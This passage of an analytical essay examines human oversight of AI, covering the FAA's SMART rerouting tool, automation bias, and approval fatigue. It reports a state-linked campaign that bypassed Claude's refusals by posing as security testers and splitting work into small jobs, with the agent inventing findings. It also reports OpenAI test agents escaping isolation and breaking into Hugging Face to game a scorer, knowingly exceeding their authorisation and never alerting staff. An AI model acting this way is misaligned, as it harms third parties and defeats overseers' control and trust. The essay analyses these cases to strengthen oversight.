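The FAA's early plans were cautious. In June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The week before the launch, Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*. In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic.

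That was 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and 24 House Democrats complained about it in a letter of 24 November. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers the letter and a hearing on 1 December, where FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating the tool with airlines. He said its use had expanded because people in the industry wanted to try it on other routes. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was part of the effort and that SMART ran separately from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark.

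The FAA's early results are encouraging but small. The agency reported 180 rerouted flights by 10 November, which saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, in a country with tens of thousands, and they saved 30 hours in total. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each original route would have taken. The FAA could test that estimate on similar flights that kept their original routes.

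Bedford told the hearing about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. His claim is plausible, and the FAA could check it by running SMART on the data available that morning and comparing its proposals with how the storm moved.

On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, the FAA halted flights across the country for about four hours. The timing led to speculation that SMART was involved. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence denied any connection. The company has an interest in saying so, but the FAA also attributed the halt to a telecommunications outage, and the report gives no evidence that SMART played a part.

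### Authority to decide and ability to judge

Officials and the supplier answer most concerns by saying that a person makes the decisions. "Humans control the airspace. Humans make decisions," Duffy told reporters. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Buckendorf goes further and says the machine never makes a decision. Based on the available descriptions, they are right about formal authority, since SMART cannot reroute a flight without human agreement.

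Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend the system on the day it launched. He objected to the agency testing an unproven system on his constituents, and said he had learned that controllers had not helped design SMART or been trained on it, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that by 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries.

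On 9 October, more than two dozen other members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety, training and oversight. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They wanted to know whether the FAA had measurable standards for SMART's performance, and why it had begun in some of the country's most crowded airspace. They also worried that the software might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That term usually describes false output from language models, but a predictive model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, for example about a storm unlike those in its training data.

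The controllers' union said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so could not judge its effect on the workforce, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Officials told Davis's outlet that testing and employee training came before the expansion. Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained its planning specialists but not the controllers. Leaving controllers out of the testing was probably a mistake, because they know which routes look efficient on a map but cause trouble in practice, and they have to handle the traffic an accepted proposal creates.

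Officials and critics are partly addressing different questions, since officials explain who is allowed to decide and critics ask whether that person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The same caution applies to a button for rejecting proposals.

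### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to check each recommendation, even on the worst day. Delta Air Lines told the Atlanta paper that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations. If each took three minutes to check, one person could review all 58 in just under three hours. If a large storm produced ten times as many, staff would have to do 29 hours of checking, probably within one afternoon, while also handling other problems. Waymo's remote workers fell behind in the blackout for much the same reason.

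Extra time to review a proposal is of little use if reviewers see only the data the software used. SMART is meant to give everyone the same picture of weather, traffic and capacity, which helps the FAA and airlines coordinate. But if a faulty weather feed shows a gap in a line of storms, the proposed route will go through the gap, and the shared picture will show the gap too. A reviewer would need a second source, such as a separate forecast or reports from pilots in the area, to notice the error.

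Some proposals may be hard to judge even with good information. Buckendorf compares SMART to a chess program that helps managers see four or five moves ahead, but a manager who can see only two moves ahead cannot check the fifth. Managers can still check whether a route crosses closed airspace or overloads a sector they know well, but they have to take the benefits elsewhere in the country largely on trust. People who can compare SMART's forecasts with the results over many days should check those benefits.

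To reject a proposal, staff also need an alternative. For now they can use the original route and the older flow system, but the FAA intends to replace that system, and planners who rarely work without SMART may become slower at doing so. Regular practice would help, as would an outage drill on a busy day. FAA equipment does fail, as it did in the November halt and in a separate telecommunications failure on the day SMART launched.

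The manager who reviews a proposal must be free to refuse it. Accepting is safer for the manager's career, because a manager who accepts a bad proposal can blame the software, while one who rejects a reroute that would have saved an hour may have to explain the delay to an airline. If the FAA asks managers to explain every refusal in writing, it should also ask them to explain a sample of their acceptances.

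Airlines have a similar problem because the recommendations come from their regulator. Bedford told senators earlier in the year that the FAA should not rely on airlines "to simply schedule however they want". In October he said SMART would only make recommendations and would not "nationalise" their schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). Whether an airline can comfortably decline a recommendation will become clearer once some have done so repeatedly.

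### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. The instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

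Experienced operators have this problem too. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between simulated aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was unreliable, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it.

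These experiments show that a person with accurate information and full authority can still miss an error they would probably have caught alone. They do not give an error rate for SMART, because the participants had to notice problems within minutes while doing other tasks, whereas SMART's reviewers look at one proposal at a time and often have longer. The students also had less at stake and far less training than FAA staff.

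A tool can improve results even if it causes automation bias. Suppose planners working alone spot 90% of bottlenecks. SMART flags 95% of them, and the planners then spot 99% of those it flags but only 59% of those it misses. Overall they now spot 97%. But about two-thirds of the bottlenecks they still miss are ones that SMART failed to flag. If the same fault affects all 22 centres, they will tend to miss bottlenecks at the same time.

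### Approval fatigue among users of computer agents

Users of computer agents face far more requests than a traffic manager does. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic reported in a 2026 post on Claude Code's automatic approval mode that users approved 93% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with fatigue, but careful users would also approve most requests from an agent that usually asked to do sensible things.

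Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works, so the fall in approvals does not necessarily mean that they stopped paying attention. But they more often stepped in after the agent had begun to act, which is acceptable when it is editing a file under version control and much less so when it is deleting a database.

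Users may review requests from agents of this kind better if the agents ask less often. If an agent asks permission 200 times a day and only five of the requested actions could cause lasting damage, hard limits can make the other 195 safe enough to run without permission. The user can then read the five requests properly. This works only if the software sorts the requests correctly, because the user won't see a dangerous request that the software labels harmless.

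### When 98% acceptance means two different things

Suppose two facilities each receive 1,000 proposals and accept 980. At the first, the tool makes 20 bad proposals, and staff find and refuse all of them. At the second, the tool makes 100 bad proposals, and staff accept everything except 20 that expire while nobody is at the desk. Because those 20 expire at random, about two are bad. The table adds a test with 50 planted errors, which are proposals the organisers know to be wrong. All the figures are invented.

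| Measure | Good tool, careful review | Worse tool, no real review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| Bad proposals accepted | 0 | 98 |
| Proposals that staff changed before accepting | 60 | 0 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 48 | 1 |
| Typical review time | 3 minutes | 5 seconds |

The last three rows show a difference between the two facilities that the acceptance rate does not. Planted errors are the most direct test, because the organisers know the right answer. Airport security services use this method when they add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. In air traffic planning, a second staff member would have to withdraw each planted proposal before it reached an airline, unless the test took place in a simulator. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when.

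The test needs enough errors to estimate the reviewers' success rate precisely. If they catch nine out of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 78% to 97%. The errors should also vary in difficulty. A route through closed airspace, for example, is easier to spot than one that depends on an outdated wind forecast.

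Review times and changes are easier to collect because the software can log them, but they are weaker evidence. Someone can leave a proposal open for three minutes without reading it. A typical review time of five seconds for complicated reroutes, however, is strong evidence that nobody is checking them. None of these measures should become a target. If managers required staff to refuse at least 5% of proposals, staff could meet the target by refusing good ones.

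Local staff in Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 proposals, or about 86%. The eight refusals are better evidence than a general assurance that staff could say no. However, the figure comes from Delta, which supports SMART, and it doesn't show why staff refused those eight or how good the other 50 were. It also counts only the proposals that specialists in Washington had already approved. If the specialists discarded many others, SMART was less accurate than 86% suggests.

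In May, Bedford said that three companies' models represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). That figure describes how well a model matches real traffic. It is weak evidence of how often the model's proposals are good or how often staff would catch a bad one. Before treating human review as a safeguard, the FAA should publish, for each centre, how often reviewers refuse or change proposals, how long reviews take, and how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. It already has some of this information if its software logs what reviewers do.

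### Agents that give the instructions themselves

In Britain, Project Bluebird is testing a much more ambitious use of AI. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main UK air traffic control company. Its researchers used real traffic data to build a detailed simulation, or digital twin, of airspace that NATS controls from its London centre. AI agents in the simulation tell aircraft to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Qualified controllers assess the agents' competence, somewhat as they would assess a trainee's.

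These agents do the separation work that SMART leaves to people, but only with simulated aircraft. In live use, having a person approve every instruction in advance would work poorly. A busy controller may give several instructions a minute, so checking each one would involve most of the original job plus an extra step. The controller would more likely supervise the agent and take over when necessary.

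Before live use, developers would have to show that serious errors are extremely rare. If an agent controlled traffic for 1,000 simulated hours without letting two aircraft get too close, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure. At 100 times normal speed, that would take one computer 30,000 hours, or 100 computers less than two weeks. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than realism, because three million hours of ordinary traffic would prove little about how the agent handles a pilot who mishears an instruction or an aircraft that suddenly loses cabin pressure.

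The next step could be a shadow trial, in which the agent receives live traffic data but nobody transmits its instructions. Researchers could compare its choices with the controller's and investigate every serious disagreement. But if the agent's instruction is to turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, researchers can't tell from the real traffic where the agent's plan would have led, so they would have to continue that plan in the simulator.

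Developers would also have to show that a controller can take over. Aircraft cannot stop and wait, so switching the agent off is safe only if someone else can control the sector almost immediately. Researchers could test this by making the agent fail without warning in heavy simulated traffic, after the controller had spent an uneventful hour watching it. If the agent could handle 30 aircraft at once but a person only 15, a controller could not manage a full sector after taking over. Until there is a fallback other than the controller, a hard limit should keep the sector to 15 aircraft, even though that gives up much of the extra capacity that might make the agent worth using.

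## An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers reviewed an AI system's work and approved its most serious steps in advance. FAA staff review proposed routes because they want flights to arrive safely, but the attackers' oversight helped their spying campaign succeed.

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Nearly all other coverage depends on it, because Anthropic holds the records of what the group asked its models to do.

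### How the operators and the agent divided the work

The group used Claude Code and built software that split each intrusion into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of these, but gave no exact number and named no victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly gives the number of organisations breached as at least 30.

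Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. Once an operator gave it a target, the agent examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. An operator then decided whether the agent should break in, whether it could use stolen logins to reach further systems, and which data to take. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

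In one example Anthropic gives, the agent spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agent worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator took five to 20 minutes to approve which data it would take. If the operator's shorter times go with the agent's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator accounted for about 3–5% of the time. That is well below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The company does not explain exactly how it measured effort, so the 80–90% it attributes to the AI is best treated as a rough estimate. That figure probably also leaves out the work of building the software around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and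 that it was the hardest part.

The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its claims before acting on them, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This arrangement saved human attention for the few steps that mattered, as does the remedy for approval fatigue among honest users. It was fairly well-designed oversight, but it served the attackers.

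### Safeguards outside the attackers' control

The purpose of the attackers' task was to cause harm, whereas the user in the Melbourne gym case had not asked the agent to harm anyone. The attackers' ability to approve the agent's actions or stop it therefore protected nobody, and more approval steps would only have given them closer control. Protection had to come from the model's refusals, Anthropic's monitoring of its customers, the targets' own defences, and information passed between the companies involved.

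Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but this safeguard was the first to fail. Claude Code bluntly refused when Toby Murray asked it for a hacking program, in a quick test he describes in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The campaign's operators got around such refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences, and by giving Claude one legitimate-looking job at a time. Real security firms do this work every day, and their requests to look for weaknesses read much like an attacker's.

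At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that such requests should raise an instant flag (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Flagging them seems reasonable, but always refusing them would also block firms that look for weaknesses in order to repair them. The model cannot tell from the conversation alone whether a request is legitimate, because the best evidence, such as a contract with the network's owner, is outside the conversation.

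Monitoring caught the campaign, but late. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the hearing that the company detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system raised the alarm and people then investigated. Even two weeks is a long time when the agent could go through a database in an afternoon. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Stopping the campaign therefore took up to about 24 days, although the group presumably lost capacity with each ban.

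Graham attributed the delay to the group's efforts to hide. It concealed where its connections came from and spread the work over many accounts, so that no single account showed the whole pattern. Monitoring is also difficult because attackers are so rare that even accurate software can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 1,000 of them used by attackers, and its software flags 90% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 900 attackers' accounts and almost 10,000 belonging to honest customers, so about one flag in 12 is right. At half an hour per flag, 34 investigators would need a month to check them.

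Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The bans show that monitoring catches some violators, but not how many it misses. Stolen accounts make monitoring harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist who ran a campaign for a month in 2026 using only access keys stolen from legitimate users, so the activity appeared to belong to the keys' owners.

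The group had taken data from several organisations before the bans took effect, and the bans could not undo that. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators had passed their access on to other teams. Only the victims could close the routes into their networks, so notifying them mattered as much as banning the Claude accounts. There is no public record of how soon the victims acted on the notifications.

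Most of the attempted intrusions failed. The targets' defences may have stopped many of them, since Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. But Anthropic has not explained the individual failures, and some may have resulted from the agent's errors or from bans that came before the operators had finished.

Anthropic gave technical traces of the attacks to its partners, including other AI laboratories, so that they could look for similar activity, though this came too late for the first victims. An attacker banned by one provider can open an account with another, and sharing such information may be the only way to stop the attacks from continuing there.

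### Doubts about the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and Murray both criticised Anthropic's report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately but did not want to make them public. This helps the organisations that received them, but a small manufacturer that did not cannot search its own records for the traces, and independent researchers cannot test Anthropic's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report does publish indicators for several later groups, which suggests that the criticism had some merit.

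Other critics doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had stepped in. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The false story about security testing partly answers Tentler's objection, but Anthropic has not published the prompts or the refusals, so outsiders can't judge how much persuasion Claude needed.

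Anthropic first announced that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and the error did not help its credibility. The corrected rate is still far too fast for a person typing, so it remains evidence of automation. But ordinary scanning programs are fast too, so speed is little evidence of how much the agent decided for itself.

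The attribution to China rests partly on evidence Anthropic has kept private. Graham also cited the choice of targets and the operators' habits, such as taking lunch breaks in the Chinese working day and observing Chinese holidays. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American company's model when the company was likely to notice, and suggested they wanted to be seen. That is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation is that they used an American model because it was among the best available.

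Anthropic has an interest in how people read the case, because it makes the company's product look powerful and Graham used it to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. But few companies would choose to announce that spies had used their product for up to two weeks before anyone noticed. Klein was also more modest than the headlines. He told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten, still needed a human operator, and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

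That modest version is credible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, so the division of labour was technically possible. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that criminals, activists and suspected state groups worked the same way, with people still choosing the targets and reviewing what the agents stole. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

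### A 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute, which is not an AI developer, tests models' ability to attack a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version did so in six of ten.

With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. If the improvement is real, it shows how sensitive long tasks are to small errors. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. An agent then needs about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry, but a modest gain in reliability can still double the number of completed attacks.

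GTG-1002's operators had to check for false results partly because one useless login could waste hours of later work. As agents make fewer such errors, attackers will have less reason to keep people involved in decisions. However, a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one with alert staff, and the exercise cannot show how many of the 30 organisations would have resisted the newer model.

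### Restricted access

A provider can also limit who gets the most dangerous functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber capability in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Critical is the top level in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

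Only a small group of testers may use Astra's full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Restricting access to vetted customers deals with the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited, because a provider can check a security firm's identity, staff and contracts before opening the account. The provider can then enforce its decision on its own servers, where nothing a user tells the model can change it. Vetted customers also have something to lose, and a smaller group is easier to monitor.

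Security then depends on the approved accounts, whose access keys can be stolen like passwords. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. All failed, but others will try. The company also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which is encouraging but may partly reflect the limits of what it can detect. Restricting which customers get access also does nothing to control a laboratory's own agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

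Restricting access also hurts defenders. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to be among the first approved testers, yet it faces the same attackers as a bank. Giving early access to the people who maintain widely used software would reduce this problem, because one fix can protect every organisation that installs it.

The restriction works only while comparable models are unavailable elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, anyone with enough computing power can use it without an account that a provider could monitor or close. Graham made a similar point, saying that Anthropic would have seen nothing if the attackers had used Chinese models. Restricting access therefore mainly gains time, and its value depends on how many weaknesses defenders repair before others have comparable models.

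### When defenders cannot wait for approval

In one 2026 case in Anthropic's report, an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A security team that works nine to five on weekdays is absent for 128 of the week's 168 hours. GTG-1002 worked mostly during Chinese office hours, and 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing is 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York in September. If an alarm went off in New York at 10 p.m. and the defence needed approval from someone who arrived at 9 a.m., the attacker would have 11 hours.

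Michael Coates, who led security at Mozilla and now invests in security companies, told the December hearing that purely human-driven defences would struggle to keep pace. He cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix weaknesses in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers can begin mass exploitation of weaknesses on a government watch list in a median of five days. The figures cover different sets of weaknesses, and Coates has a financial interest in the remedy, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. Royal Hansen of Google added that Gmail and Chrome had used earlier forms of AI for almost a decade to block attacks without a person involved.

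The main objection is that a defence powerful enough to stop an attacker can also shut down the organisation it protects. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. It was a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once, and no attacker was involved. An AI agent that defends a network could also report an intrusion that never happened, much as Claude reported false successes to GTG-1002. An attacker who knows that a defence disconnects suspicious machines may try to trigger it.

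Each side is right about some actions. Software can safely act alone when a mistake would affect few people and staff could undo it quickly. Human approval is worth the delay when a mistake could halt a service many people depend on or destroy something permanently.

| Defensive action | Harm if the alarm is false | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Record the activity and alert staff | A few minutes of staff time | Automatic |
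| End a session and ask the user to log in again | A short interruption | Automatic |
| Hold an unusually large transfer of data | A late delivery | Automatic, until staff can review it |
| Disconnect one office computer | One person cannot work | Automatic, up to a fixed number |
| Install a security update | Computers that receive it may fail | Automatic in small batches, with a way to reverse it |
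| Disconnect a server that many people use | A whole service stops | A person on call decides |
| Erase a computer | Data and evidence disappear | A person decides |

Delaying outgoing data is especially useful against spies, because theft is the one step nobody can undo. Mistakenly delaying a legitimate file does less harm than missing a theft, which may include a company's designs.

The fixed number in the table matters because an automatic defence needs a hard limit as much as any other fast system. Suppose a company has 5,000 office computers and its software wrongly disconnects one in 1,000 each day. Five people lose an hour's work, which most companies could accept. But if a bad update makes the software flag every computer, all 5,000 go offline within minutes. With a cap of 20 an hour, the company loses 20 and a member of staff is phoned. The cap would also slow the response to a real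 attack on hundreds of machines, so the person phoned must be able to lift it immediately, at any hour.

The person on call needs to know beforehand what will happen if a shared server is disconnected. A hospital that has practised working on paper for six hours can disconnect its records system on a strong suspicion, but a hospital without that practice will probably wait for proof. An attacker who needs three hours may have finished by then.

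## The Hugging Face break-in: when the operator does not know what its agents are doing

The spies who used Claude Code picked their targets and approved each break-in. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI was running the agents in a test, and did not find evidence that they were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

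Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack, the weeks before it and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information, and it limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The records were so long that the three had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, read most of them, and they caught it making mistakes. Their counts are therefore estimates, though they draw on the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and a copy of the messages the agents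 exchanged.

### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a secret piece of text that shows an attack has worked. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

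Prior approval was not feasible with tens of thousands of agents, some running for days. OpenAI instead set a hard limit, isolating the agents from each other and from the internet, and relied on security software to alert staff to suspicious activity. The isolation failed, and agents could reach each other and the internet.

Many of the agents also had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited with the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model.

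### The attack of 11 to 13 July

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on what had become a message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. Some assigned work to others, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents claimed jobs, asked each other to hold off using shared equipment, and passed on their notes when they were running out of time. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that would help only the others.

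On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access in several parts. They read private data, copied four private collections of code and gathered keys to other services, including the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

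Nobody at OpenAI knowingly stopped the attack. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process ended them before they had finished. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The damage might have been much worse if the coordinators had kept going, so the actual damage is a poor measure of what OpenAI's oversight could prevent.

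### How a test score led to a break-in

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's report largely gives the more obvious explanation, that they were trying to steal the answers.

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any agent could calculate its flag without attacking its target. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected a scorer to examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. To fool the scorer, they needed to know how it worked. Hugging Face might have held records of earlier runs that would show this, but some of the relevant datasets were private, and breaking in was a way to read them.

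The agents attacked another company largely to get around a transcript check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. However, the two motives overlap, and the investigators did not have time to closely check the work of the AI model that sorted the agents into these categories. The distinction still matters for prevention, because removing answers from the internet would discourage an agent looking for answers, but an agent trying to get a passing score may attack anything that seems to prevent it from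 passing.

The agents did not have to be hostile towards Hugging Face to do any of this, because passwords, computing power and access to other people's systems are useful for almost any goal. An agent that cannot reach its goal by permitted means therefore has a reason to acquire them. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist, whereas an agent that gives up easily would stop at the first refusal. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were ones that no model had ever solved.

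Training had also rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

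A month before the two reports, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's remark better than Fortune's suggestion. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons.

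A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A model's ability to recognise the limits of its authorisation is therefore a weak safeguard, especially when other agents are already ignoring those limits.

No agent alerted a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so, and some agents reported their concerns to the message board instead. OpenAI could give every agent a simple way to contact staff. If each of the 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it, the chance of at least one report would be about 70%. These agents influenced each other too much to be independent, so the real chance could be lower, but the channel would take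 little effort to set up.

These results do not show how often customers' agents would do the same. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the software and instructions from its commercial products made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. If this result holds up, the same reduction would cut the 700 agents that took part in the attack to roughly seven. Even that few could matter, because a single agent started the message board.

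### Warnings before the attack, and a phone call after it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what was happening. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent in training use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

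The agents then generated so much activity that they knocked out an internal service on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day, discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and repaired it. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or appreciate what the communication between agents meant. Some agents in the new tests were back on the internet within hours.

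Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. Investigating staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own records, but it is unclear when it recognised them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July in an announcement it has since updated (OpenAI, 2026).

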